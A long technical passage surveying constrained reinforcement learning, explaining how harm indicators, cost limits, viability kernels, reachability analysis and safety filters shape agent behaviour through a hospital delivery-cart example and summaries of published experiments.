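Roy and colleagues, writing about the behaviour of computer-controlled characters in video games, argue that acceptable frequencies are comparatively easy to choose. They point out that with an arbitrary cost, a designer may have no idea what limit is sensible, and one earlier team had to train an unconstrained agent first to see what costs were typical. An indicator avoids this step because its limit, expressed as a rate, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how often the agent may do the thing in question. They say such a limit needs "minimal to no tuning".

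To show what the alternative involves, they trained agents to reach a goal while meeting up to three other requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time, and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. Each requirement had an indicator, which they multiplied by a fixed weight and subtracted from the reward. They tried every combination of seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

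| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | Two met both requirements and did well at the task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well at the task |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal, so any weight works for that requirement. Lava often lies in the way, so the agent walks through it if the weight on avoiding it is low and neglects the goal if that weight is high. The grid of weights was coarse, and a good combination of three weights may lie between the values tried. Still, finding one by trial and error requires a search that grows sevenfold with each new requirement.

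When Roy and colleagues specified the limits directly and trained with Lagrange multipliers, the agent learned the task under each requirement on its own. With five requirements at once, it met all the limits but failed at the task entirely, because it settled into a trivial behaviour. The limits needed little tuning, but Roy and colleagues had to adjust the training method by adding a constraint that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes before it could do the task within the limits.

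A designer can read the limit as a frequency, which makes it easier to understand than a penalty weight, but the designer still has to decide which frequency is right. For a game character, allowing 1% of the time in lava is a matter of taste, and a wrong choice harms nobody.

### Nine quiet wards and a tenth

Suppose that the cart's trips are divided equally among ten wards. In nine of them it never touches anyone, and in the tenth it touches someone on every trip. The expected cost is

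$$J_c = \sum_{w} \mu(w)\, v(w) = 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1,$$

where $\mu(w)$ is the share of trips in ward $w$ and $v(w)$ is the expected cost of a trip there. The policy meets the limit.

The agent has an incentive to find such policies. A single Lagrange multiplier applies the same penalty to contact in every ward, so the agent makes contact where avoiding it would sacrifice the most reward. That could be the ward whose patients are slowest to move aside.

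The behavior that the limit permits from one starting state also depends on how often runs begin in other states. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which the average of a constrained score must not fall below zero. Runs that begin on the right automatically gain a point on this score, while runs that begin on the left offer a move that increases reward but loses a point. If every run begins on the left, the agent may never make the move. If three-quarters of runs begin there, it may make the move a third of the time, and if half do, it may make it every time. Similarly, if the hospital opened ten more wards without contact, the old limit would permit contact on every trip in a second ward. The averaging applies to any mixture of starting conditions, including the prompts that people send to a language model.

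### A limit for every starting state

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, object to this averaging on two grounds: any particular state may be unsafe as long as the others make up for it, and nobody can tell from the average which states those are. They replace the single constraint with one for each starting state,

$$v(s) \le d \quad \text{for every feasible starting state } s,$$

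where $v(s)$ is the expected total cost of runs that begin in $s$. A state is feasible if at least one policy keeps its expected cost within the limit. The exception for infeasible states is necessary because some situations are beyond rescue. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so if an obstacle is 5 metres away, no policy avoids a collision.

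To enforce so many constraints, they train a neural network that gives each state its own Lagrange multiplier. If a state is comfortably within its limit, its multiplier is zero. If no policy can bring it within the limit, the multiplier keeps rising, so a very large value is a sign that the state is infeasible. In their experiments, they used 2 as the threshold.

If every starting state is feasible, a policy that meets all the separate limits also meets the average one, because the average of numbers no greater than $d$ is also no greater than $d$. In the hospital, separate limits would require contact in the tenth ward to fall from every trip to one in ten, but would also allow contact on one trip in ten in each of the other nine wards. They would even out the permitted contact without necessarily reducing the total. Each limit still applies to an average over runs that begin in the same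 state, so the cart could also keep mixing routes within a ward.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on two Safety Gym tasks where the agent was to take a dangerous action on at most 10% of steps. In 100 test episodes per task, their final policies exceeded this limit in 3 episodes on one task and 8 on the other. Three methods that limit only the average exceeded it in 47 to 77 episodes. The new method earned less reward on both tasks, and on one it earned 7.5 compared with 11 to 19 for the others. It also took dangerous actions less often, on about 6% of steps compared with 10 to 17%. A lower average would by itself have reduced the number of episodes over 10%, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having a limit for each state.

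They also prove, under strong assumptions about convexity, that the best reward under separate limits is at least as high as under the average limit. A stricter constraint cannot raise the best attainable reward, so under these assumptions the two best rewards must be equal where every starting state is feasible, and we learn little from the theorem about tasks such as these. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, criticise the method for its strong assumptions and report that it performs poorly in practice.

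Their own "state-wise" constraint instead limits the expected cost at each time step, which they enforce by limiting the expected value of the largest cost in a run. The algorithm stores the largest cost so far and counts only increases over it. With an indicator cost, the largest cost in a run is 1 if the run ever enters $H$ and 0 if it doesn't, so the constraint limits the probability of ever visiting $H$. The agent incurs a cost only at the first harmful step, and the run can continue after it. The probability is still an average over starting states, so the policy that touches someone on every trip to the tenth ward would satisfy a limit of 0.1.

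### The worst fraction of runs

Yang and colleagues show that a policy can meet a limit on average cost even when most of its runs exceed that limit. In their simplest example, an agent has two chances to move, and each move gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. With a limit of 1.95, a policy that moves with probability 0.9 each time meets the limit with an average cost of 1.8, but 81% of its runs have a cost of 2. They propose limiting the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) instead, which is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ it is the average over the worst tenth.

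A limit on the average number of harmful steps over the worst tenth of runs can distinguish policies with the same expected count. In the earlier comparison, cart A touched someone for one step in every run, while cart B pinned someone for 100 steps in one run out of 100. Over the worst tenth of runs, cart A averages 1 harmful step and cart B averages 10, so a limit of 1 allows only cart A.

When no run can cost more than 1, conditional value at risk adds less. If contact happens with probability $P$, then

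$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{P}{\alpha}\right),$$

so limiting it to 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.1$ amounts to limiting the probability of contact to 0.01. The policy with constant contact in the tenth ward fails, since its worst tenth of trips has a cost of 1. A policy with contact on one trip in ten in that ward and none elsewhere passes, and the same patients still bear all of it. Ma and colleagues make this objection to percentile limits in general: they look at the bad runs but still average over where the runs begin.

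The difference can be large for longer runs. Yang and colleagues trained agents to navigate past dangerous areas. Each step in a dangerous area had a cost of 1, and the limit was 15 per run. They then tested the final policies on 300 runs.

| Agent | Average cost | Worst tenth of runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Limit on the average | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
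| Limit on the worst half | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Limit on the worst tenth | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The agent with a limit on its average cost stayed within that limit, but nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of its runs. Those runs were much worse than the worst runs of the agent with no constraint. Limiting the average cost of the worst tenth reduced it from 141.8 to 14.3, but the agent's return was negative. Each method had only three training runs, so one bad policy could account for much of the 141.8. The method that limits the worst tenth also treats the total cost as normally distributed, which poorly describes a count that is zero in most runs.

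### A limit of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, reject positive limits for serious harms. They accept such limits for battery use, wear and the like, where a moderate amount is fine, but see no meaningful "acceptable" amount of catastrophic failure. They argue that choosing a positive limit confuses the problem statement with a setting of the algorithm. Their evidence is that the amount of violation an agent needs to make progress in training varies greatly between tasks, from well below 1 on tasks with a speed limit to around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks. A researcher who picks a limit because training works at that value is therefore tuning the algorithm, not determining how much harm should be tolerated.

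When $\gamma > 0$, an agent meets a cost limit of zero exactly when its probability of ever entering $H$ is zero. The expected total cost is a sum of the terms $\gamma^t P(s_t \in H)$, none of which can be negative. If the sum is zero, then $P(s_t \in H) = 0$ at every step. The probability of ever entering $H$ is at most the sum of these probabilities, so it is also zero. Conversely, an agent that enters $H$ with probability zero has an expected total cost of zero.

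With a limit of zero, the count, the discounted count and the probability therefore all impose the same requirement. The cart can no longer make any of the trades. It can't take the short route even occasionally, substitute strikes for scrapes, or touch anyone in any ward it visits. The best policy no longer needs randomness, because zero is the lowest possible cost and a limit there touches the solid of policies along a face instead of cutting through it.

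Methods that put safety first when training an agent to meet this limit tend to produce policies that avoid harm by doing very little. Wagner and colleagues instead require each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction that a small policy change could bring (75% in their main experiments), which leaves room to improve the reward as well. They compared their method with ten others on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with the limit for all ten set to zero. Their method had no violations in 98 to 100% of episodes on the circling task and the two speed-limit tasks, but in only 66 to 79% on the tasks of pushing a box or reaching a goal. The older algorithm CPO did better on the goal tasks, at 82 and 86%, but with negative reward. No method came close to zero violations on the harder tasks, partly because the cost signal is so sparse.

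Wagner and colleagues also raised the limit to 15 for four of the other methods. The share of CPO's episodes without a violation fell from 99% to 0.1% in one speed-limit task and from 99% to 54% in the circling task. They conclude that the looser limit made agents less safe on the easier tasks without much gain in reward, but their figures are more mixed. In the circling task, CPO's average reward rose from about 1 to 8.3, even though that average counts every episode with a violation as zero.

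A trained policy may still have violations, perhaps in a third of its episodes, so someone has to decide what rate is acceptable before using it. This rate need not equal the limit used in training, and it can be positive even if that limit was zero. For example, a hospital could train its cart with a limit of zero and accept the result only if tests show contact on fewer than, say, one trip in ten thousand.

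Sometimes no policy can meet a limit of zero. For example, a visitor may walk into a parked cart, which $H$ counts as contact. Every policy then has a positive expected cost and violates the limit, whether it has contact once in a million trips or on every trip. When the limit is impossible to meet, an algorithm that uses a Lagrange multiplier raises the multiplier indefinitely. When Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, learning collapsed, and they had to rescale the multipliers to stabilize it.

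Wagner and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of their method approaches the lowest achievable cost and, among policies with that cost, the highest reward. Under this rule, no gain in reward can justify any increase in harm. If keeping a cart in a locked storeroom leads to even slightly fewer collisions with visitors than sending it on its rounds, the cart stays in the storeroom, however many deliveries the hospital loses. To get its linen delivered, the hospital has to set a positive limit or redefine $H$ to exclude contacts that the cart can't prevent.

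## Where to draw the boundary of the harmful set

Excluding contacts that the cart can't prevent makes $H$ smaller. A designer may also want to add states to $H$, because once the cart is touching someone, it is too late to avoid the contact.

Suppose the cart is moving down a narrow corridor at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance from speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ is $v^2/2a$, which here is 2 metres. If a patient is sitting 1 metre ahead in a wheelchair with locked wheels, the cart will hit the patient at about 1.4 metres per second even if it brakes at once. The indicator cost is still 0 because the cart has not touched anyone yet, but the state is *doomed*, meaning that no choice of actions can keep the cart out of $H$.

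If the same patient is 3 metres ahead, the cart can still stop with a metre to spare. This state is merely hazardous. The cart can avoid harm, but harm is more likely than at a lower speed because the floor may be wet or the cart may brake late. The designer can therefore limit $H$ to states in which harm occurs, add the doomed states, or add some hazardous states as well.

Many published harmful sets consist mostly of hazards rather than actual harm. CRAX assigns a cost of 1 when a robot breaks a speed limit, and the drone example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* does the same when a drone's battery is at 14%, even though the robot has injured nobody and the drone is still flying. Hazards are often easier to test for than injuries, and they occur more often, which gives a learning algorithm more examples to learn from. But the total cost then counts seconds of speeding, and converting a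 limit on speeding into a limit on collisions requires knowing how often speeding leads to a collision.

### The viability kernel

Nobody has to list the doomed states by hand, because they follow from $H$ and from how the world moves. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the agent out of $H$ for good. Other authors call it the largest feasible set. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the set $\mathcal{K}_0$ of all states outside $H$ and shrink it step by step:

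$$\mathcal{K}_{k+1} = \{\, s \in \mathcal{K}_k : \text{some action is certain to lead from } s \text{ into } \mathcal{K}_k \,\}.$$

From a state in $\mathcal{K}_k$, the agent can stay out of $H$ for at least the next $k$ steps. Each set contains the next, and Wang and Zhang prove that, under some continuity conditions, their intersection is the viability kernel.

For the cart at 2 metres per second, $\mathcal{K}_0$ contains every gap greater than zero. Under full braking, the cart travels 1.5 metres in the first second and 0.5 metres in the next, so $\mathcal{K}_1$ contains the gaps above 1.5 metres and $\mathcal{K}_2$ those above 2 metres. The cart has then stopped, so further steps remove nothing. At any speed $v$, the kernel contains the gaps above $v^2/2$. If a heavy load of linen halves the braking, the required gap at 2 metres per second doubles to 4 metres, although $H$ stays the same.

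The word "certain" makes the definition hard to apply when the world is random. If a visitor may walk into a parked cart, even the parked cart is outside the kernel, but it isn't doomed either, because the visitor may walk past. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that in random settings much of the state space may carry some unavoidable chance of harm, which makes a strict yes-or-no definition impractical.

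The designer can draw the boundary with a threshold on the probability of failure. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) calls a state unsafe if the probability of eventually reaching a failure from it exceeds a chosen number $\theta$. That probability depends on what the agent does later, so the unsafe set changes with the policy.

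Their smallest example has a quick action, a slow action and a threshold of 0.85 on the probability of failure. An agent that always takes the quick action fails with probability 0.89, which is too high. An agent that takes it once and the slow action from then on fails with probability 0.82, which is acceptable. A simple learning algorithm evaluates each action by assuming that the agent follows its current policy afterwards. When that policy is to take the slow action, the algorithm rates the quick action as acceptable and switches to it. When the policy is to take the quick action, the algorithm rates it as unacceptable and switches back, so it never settles on a policy. Lee and colleagues add further constraints to the algorithm to prevent this.

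### When doomed states belong in $H$

An expected cost over a long horizon already penalises states from which harm can no longer be avoided. A cart that is 1 metre from the patient and moving towards them at 2 metres per second, too fast to stop in time, has an indicator cost of 0 now, but its expected future cost is at least 1 without discounting. An algorithm that estimates future costs correctly will therefore avoid such states even if $H$ contains only states of contact.

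If the cost limit is zero and runs never end, adding the doomed states to $H$ doesn't change which policies are acceptable. Any run that enters a doomed state later enters the original $H$, so its policy was already over the limit. If the limit is positive, the same limit allows fewer collisions after the addition, because the steps spent in doomed states before each collision also count toward the cost.

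If a rule checks only the next step, $H$ must include the doomed states. Suppose the cart is 3 metres from the patient, and the rule forbids any action that would put the cart in $H$ one second later. If $H$ leaves out the doomed states, the rule allows the cart to continue at 2 metres per second, because it will still be 1 metre from the patient after that second. From there, every available action leads to a collision. If $H$ includes the doomed states, the rule forbids continuing and the cart has to brake. After one second of braking, the cart is 1.5 metres away, moving at 1 metre per second, and needs only half a metre to stop.

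Robotics researchers often use such a rule as a *safety filter*, a program that checks each proposed action and substitutes a backup action if the check fails. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes a version in which an action passes if a fixed backup policy could still avoid failure from the resulting state. The set of states from which that policy can avoid failure may be smaller than the viability kernel. If the cart's backup policy brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, the filter requires 4 metres of stopping distance, while full braking needs 2.

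Short training rounds can also miss harm that is already unavoidable. If a round ends at the hour with the cart 1 metre from the patient at full speed, the recorded cost is 0 and the agent has no reason to brake near the end. Discounting has a similar effect when decisions are frequent, because a collision two seconds away may be hundreds of steps away and so add little to the discounted cost.

### Sets that are too small or too large

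If a filter's harmful set is too small, its warnings come too late. Under a rule that forbids the cart from coming within half a metre of a person, regardless of speed, a cart moving at 2 metres per second would start braking at that distance and still hit the person at 1.7 metres per second.

A fixed margin of 2 metres covers the cart's stopping distance at full speed, but it also forbids the cart from handing medicine to a nurse. If someone is always within 2 metres of a ward's door, the cart can't deliver there at all. Yet at half a metre per second, the cart needs only 12.5 centimetres to stop.

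Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of excess caution in a simulated quadrotor. It had to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5, but part of the circle lay outside that band. One method they tested used a hand-designed safety function that treated far too many states as unsafe. The quadrotor stayed within the band but only flew horizontally, so it tracked the circle badly.

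The viability kernel alone won't reveal that a harmful set makes the task impossible, since a cart that can stay parked in an empty storeroom is perfectly viable. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, use a test that includes the goal. Let $g(s) \le 0$ mean that the agent is at its goal and $h(s) > 0$ that it is in $H$. For a given policy in a world without randomness, define

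$$V(s_0) = \min_T \max\Bigl\{\, g(s_T),\; \max_{t \le T} h(s_t) \Bigr\}.$$

This value is at most zero exactly when the agent reaches the goal at some time $T$ without entering $H$ on the way. A hospital could compute it for each ward under the best available policy to find out before training whether a proposed $H$ makes some deliveries impossible. The test ignores everything after arrival, so a cart passes even if it reaches the ward at full speed just in front of a patient.

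### Harm that the agent cannot observe

A designer may define $H$ by a quantity that the agent's sensors do not measure. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a safety filter that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. Over 20 trials, a filter with both an ordinary and an infrared camera always lifted the pan in time, while a filter with only the ordinary camera failed 85% of the time.

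The usual accuracy figure would have understated this problem. A simple classifier using the ordinary camera's images was right about overheating 87% of the time, but safe examples far outnumbered unsafe ones. When Kim and colleagues gave the two kinds equal weight, accuracy fell to 63%. They estimated that an ordinary image removed only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for an infrared image.

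In another task, the agent could observe the harm but not the states that led to it. The robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice, and a spill counted as harm. With only a camera, the model recognised spills with 99% accuracy once they had happened. But in 50 trials with a full bottle, it estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. Adding a touch sensor to the robot's finger reduced this to one movement. Kim and colleagues could reduce both problems without extra sensors at run time, by using the sensors in training or by adjusting the filter's threshold, but the robot became more cautious.

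Some extra caution is unavoidable if safe and unsafe states look alike to the agent. At 2 metres per second, an empty cart needs 2 metres to stop and a fully loaded one needs 4. If the cart's load sensor breaks, the cart has to keep 4 metres away at that speed even when it is empty.

Mootz and colleagues measure what share of safe actions a filter must refuse because of how a robot represents its observations. They group recorded actions into cells, each containing similar actions taken in situations that the robot represents similarly. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one unsafe action. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe actions has to refuse every cell that contains one, so the share of safe actions it refuses is at least the overlap. If 300 of 1,000 safe actions share cells with unsafe ones, the filter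 refuses at least 30% of the safe actions.

The overlap depends on cell size, and a practical filter can make different decisions within a cell. Still, the measure matched performance in a simulated visual navigation task, where Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use safety labels: training a classifier on an existing representation, training the shared representation on the labels too, and training a separate representation just for safety. The separate representation had the lowest overlap, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. However, no representation can recover information that the sensors didn't record.

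### Computing the larger set during training

*Reachability analysis*, a branch of control theory, computes which states lead unavoidably to a given set. Classical methods solve an equation on a grid over all states, which becomes too expensive when the state has many components. Yu and colleagues instead let a neural network learn the answer alongside the policy. They describe $H$ by a function $h$ that is positive in harmful states and at most zero elsewhere, and define the value of a state as the worst $h$ that the agent will ever reach if it does its best to avoid harm. In a world without randomness, this value satisfies

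$$V(s) = \max\Bigl\{\, h(s),\; \min_a V(s') \Bigr\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows from action $a$. The worst value ahead is either the present one or the worst one after the best next action. The viability kernel is the set where $V(s) \le 0$.

With the indicator as $h$, this value is 0 in the kernel and 1 everywhere else. With a graded $h$, the value also shows how much room is left. If $h$ is minus the gap in metres, the cart at 2 metres per second has a value of −1 when the patient is 3 metres ahead, because it can stop with a metre to spare. When the patient is 1 metre ahead, the value is +1, because the cart would need another metre to stop.

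Their algorithm maximises reward while keeping the current policy's value at or below zero in every starting state where this is possible, with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. In a simple problem with only a position and a speed, the learned set closely matched the kernel computed by a numerical solver. On the quadrotor task, the trained policy had no violations and tracked nearly optimally. Methods with a limit on the total cost or a fixed penalty earned more reward, but only by leaving the permitted band. While it learns, the algorithm explores the edge of the kernel, which leads to more violations early in training.

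Ganai and colleagues extended the approach to random worlds by estimating the probability of ever visiting $H$. For a given policy, they write this probability as

$$\phi(s) = \max\bigl\{\, \mathbf{1}[s \in H],\; \mathbb{E}[\phi(s')] \bigr\}.$$

The probability of reaching $H$ is 1 if the agent is already in $H$, and otherwise it is the average of the same probability over the possible next states. RESPO judges a policy by its total discounted cost rather than its worst violation. If only the worst violation counted, then once a large one was unavoidable, the agent could add any number of smaller ones without changing the value, and nothing would ensure that it returned to safety when it could. RESPO also gives more weight to reward in states where a safe policy is likely to avoid harm, and more to cost in states where it is not.

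They compared RESPO with eight other methods, including that of Yu and colleagues, on simulated robots. On a Safety Gym task with buttons and moving obstacles, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. On a running task, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward of the safety methods. However, its network learns a discounted version of $\phi$, which understates the chance of distant harm. Lee and colleagues argue that the probability must be undiscounted to ensure safety.

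### Learning the kernel from recorded data

Two papers from November 2026 estimate the kernel *offline*, from recorded data, so the agent doesn't have to cause harm to learn about it. Wang and Zhang train one classifier for each set $\mathcal{K}_k$. A recorded step is a positive example if it involves no violation and ends in a state that the previous classifier kept. The new classifier keeps a state if it estimates that at least 10% of the recorded behaviour there leads to a positive example. Wrongly removing a state is worse for the method than wrongly keeping one, because later rounds can't restore a removed state and may also remove the states that lead to it. The method therefore always keeps a state in round $k$ if at least $k$ harmless steps follow it in the recording. The classifiers give yes-or-no answers without discounting, so a distant harm counts as much as a near one.

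Wang and Zhang tested the result on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a circular obstacle. With 200,000 recorded steps, the method misclassified 0.42% of non-viable states as viable and 0.62% of viable states as non-viable. FISOR, an earlier offline method, misclassified none of the non-viable states but 5.52% of the viable ones. Wang and Zhang's set is more accurate overall, but a hospital might prefer FISOR's errors, because mistaking a non-viable state for a viable one is the error that leads to a collision in the car test.

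Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, build $h$ directly from the recorded cost: −1 if the cost is zero and 25 if it is positive. They then learn a discounted version of the worst future violation,

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V(s')\},$$

with $s'$ the result of the best recorded action, and treat a state as safe if $V(s) \le 0$. The choice of 25 affects how far ahead the warning reaches. If a violation is certain in $k$ steps, the formula gives $V = 26\gamma^k - 1$. At their discount factor of 0.99, this is positive up to 324 steps ahead and negative beyond that, so even a perfect calculation would classify a state 325 steps before a certain violation as safe. With 1 in place of 25, the warning would reach only 68 steps.

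Both papers tested their policies on standard datasets of recorded robot and driving data. Wang and Zhang compared their method with six others on 17 tasks, and Keswani and colleagues compared theirs with seven others on 26 tasks. Both new methods stayed within the cost limit on every task. The table compares their averages with those of FISOR, the only reachability method that both papers included. A cost of 1 is exactly at the limit.

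| Study and tasks | Limit per episode | New method: reward, cost | FISOR: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang, robots | 10 | 0.56, 0.04 | 0.43, 0.17 |
| Wang and Zhang, driving | 10 | 0.58, 0.03 | 0.40, 0.38 |
| Keswani and colleagues, Safety-Gymnasium | 10 | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.33, 0.39 |
| Keswani and colleagues, other robots | 5 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.39, 0.10 |
| Keswani and colleagues, driving | 5 | 0.35, 0.70 | 0.36, 0.25 |

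Wang and Zhang's method improved on FISOR in both reward and cost. Part of its success comes from imitating recorded behaviour with high reward and low cost, and it uses the learned kernel only to check the resulting actions. On the robot tasks, imitation alone achieved higher reward than the full method, with a cost close to the limit. Keswani and colleagues' method improved reward on the robot tasks, but on the driving tasks its reward was about the same as FISOR's and its cost was almost three times as high.

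These averages don't show that the agents stayed in the kernel. Even 0.04 of a limit of 10 is an average cost of 0.4 per episode, and an agent that stays in the kernel has a cost of zero. Keswani and colleagues checked their network's classifications more directly on three tasks where violations occurred. The network had classified the agent's action as safe in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that were later followed by a violation. Some of those actions may have been harmless, with the mistake coming later, but Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee safety in each state.

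### How errors in $H$ spread

Reachability methods take $H$ as given, so even a perfect calculation gives the wrong result if $H$ is wrong. Suppose the hospital forgets to include the cart rolling over a drip line. The kernel then contains the states in which this happens and those from which the cart can no longer avoid it. More data or a better network won't correct this, because nothing in the calculation marks those states as harmful.

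Wrongly labeling a safe state as harmful can also remove other states from the kernel. If a faulty test counts an empty doorway as harmful, the kernel loses the doorway and every state from which the cart can't stop before reaching it. The wards behind it become unreachable. In general, enlarging $H$ can shrink the kernel but never expand it, since any policy that avoids the larger set also avoids the smaller one.

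The risk is greater when the harmful set comes from a learned classifier. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a robot that computes doomed states from camera images, for example to avoid spilling a bag's contents. This extends reachability analysis to harms that are hard to write as equations, but only if they are visible in the images. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that safety filters of this kind cannot prevent types of failure absent from their training data. They can even miss known failures, because the learned model overestimates the safety of unfamiliar situations.

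Correcting $H$ normally requires recomputing the kernel, since these filters are built for one fixed set. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a way to change the set while the robot is running. It specifies failures by their similarity to one another in the robot's internal representation, and a calibrated threshold determines the size of the harmful set. If that threshold is too strict or too loose, the filter again forbids useful actions or warns too late.

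## Training from a zero-or-one cost

Even if the hospital's $H$ contains exactly the right states, the cart still has to learn to avoid them, and an indicator cost can be hard to learn from.

Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, show why the specification is sound. A harmful state immediately adds 1 to the total, and no later cost can be negative, so any state with an expected total cost below 1 must lie outside $H$. Without randomness, this test can identify the safe states exactly. They also allow other costs, because informative gradients may help training. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accept the indicator in principle but think designers generally need a smoother cost, such as one that stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly.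 With such a cost, the method may treat some safe states as unsafe.

### No signal before the first contact

A cart that passes 5 centimetres from a patient's foot and one that passes 2 metres away both have a cost of 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that most algorithms train a *cost critic*, a network that predicts the total future cost from each state, and use it to make actions with higher predicted costs less likely. If the critic's training data contain no contact, it learns to predict zero everywhere, and every action looks equally safe. Raising the Lagrange multiplier doesn't help, because it only scales the predicted cost, which is zero for every action.

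The expected cost has a gradient even though the cost itself jumps from 0 to 1, because the expected cost changes smoothly as the policy shifts its probabilities. But the agent has to estimate that gradient from its own runs. If contact happens in one round out of 1,000 and the agent learns from batches of 20 rounds, 98% of batches contain no contact and give an estimated contact rate of zero. The rest give an estimate of at least 5%, which is 50 times the true rate, so the estimates are right only on average. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the true rate takes about 100,000 rounds, and the number grows as the cart gets safer.

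The reward rarely has this problem. In Safety Gym, for example, the reward includes a bonus for each step towards the goal, so the agent learns about progress at every step, but about safety only when it does something unsafe. Ray and colleagues note that standard agents that neither store old experience nor learn a model of the world must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

The indicator itself gives no warning that a harmful state is near. If two hospitals differ only in whether $H$ includes a state the cart has never visited, the cart's recorded costs are the same in both, so no algorithm that learns only from those costs could behave differently. A cost that rises near people could distinguish the hospitals if the cart had come close to that state. The designer could also run the test for $H$ on states the cart has predicted but not visited, but usually the agent receives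 the result only for states it visits.

### Estimates that run low

Algorithms also introduce error when they choose the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose two actions each have a true expected cost of 0.1, and each estimate is independently either 0 or 0.2 with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average, but the lower of the two is 0 three times out of four, so it averages 0.05, half the true cost. The critic then uses this low estimate to estimate the cost of the previous state, which spreads the error to earlier states.

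Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that dangerous actions with high rewards look safe when the critic underestimates cost, and that this is a major cause of violations during training. They tested CPO, which solves a small constrained problem at each update and limits how far the policy can move, and the PID method, which damps the swings of the Lagrange multiplier. In several environments, both algorithms' critics consistently predicted less than the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes.

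The same thing would happen with a graded cost, since it only requires noisy estimates and choosing the lowest one. An indicator of rare harm makes the problem worse because the estimates are noisier.

### The 2019 baselines

In Ray and colleagues' first results on Safety Gym, performance depended heavily on the algorithm. They set a limit of 25 harmful steps per 1,000-step episode and averaged over the 18 constrained environments, with three training runs in each. The table shows each return divided by that of ordinary PPO, which ignored the cost. "Violation" is the average cost above the limit, also divided by PPO's.

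| Algorithm | Return | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Both constrained algorithms learned from the same indicator, so the difference between 0.03 and 0.59 comes from the algorithms. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors. The multiplier method came close to the limit but gave up much of the reward. With the four-legged Doggo, the method's return was zero to three decimal places, although ordinary PPO had learned to walk.

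A limit of 25 also gives the agent plenty of unsafe steps to keep learning from, since an agent exactly at the limit does something unsafe on one step in 40. An agent that meets a limit of zero no longer produces any such examples.

### AutoCost

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained CPO, and PPO with a multiplier, in Safety Gym under much lower limits. Both methods brought the average cost down to about 0.5 when that was the limit, but with a limit of zero they still had violations after training had settled. The researchers observed that the cost oscillates around the limit. An indicator's total can't fall below zero, so every swing away from a limit of zero is a violation.

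He and colleagues then tried limits of −0.1 and −1. No policy can have a negative number of harmful steps, so the agent always violates these limits. CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but its reward dropped sharply because it now only minimized the cost. PPO with a multiplier behaved much as it had with a limit of zero. He and colleagues explain that a negative limit applies about the same penalty at every update. A larger multiplier would also have no effect wherever the critic estimates the same cost for every action.

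Next they replaced the indicator with a cost based on distance. If $D(s)$ is the distance to the nearest hazard, the cost was

$$c(s_t) = \max\{D(s_{t-1}) - D(s_t),\; 0\},$$

so every step towards a hazard had a cost equal to the distance covered. CPO quickly reached zero violations but earned little reward. PPO with a multiplier ended with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward. The other costs that they designed by hand also failed to give both zero violations and good reward.

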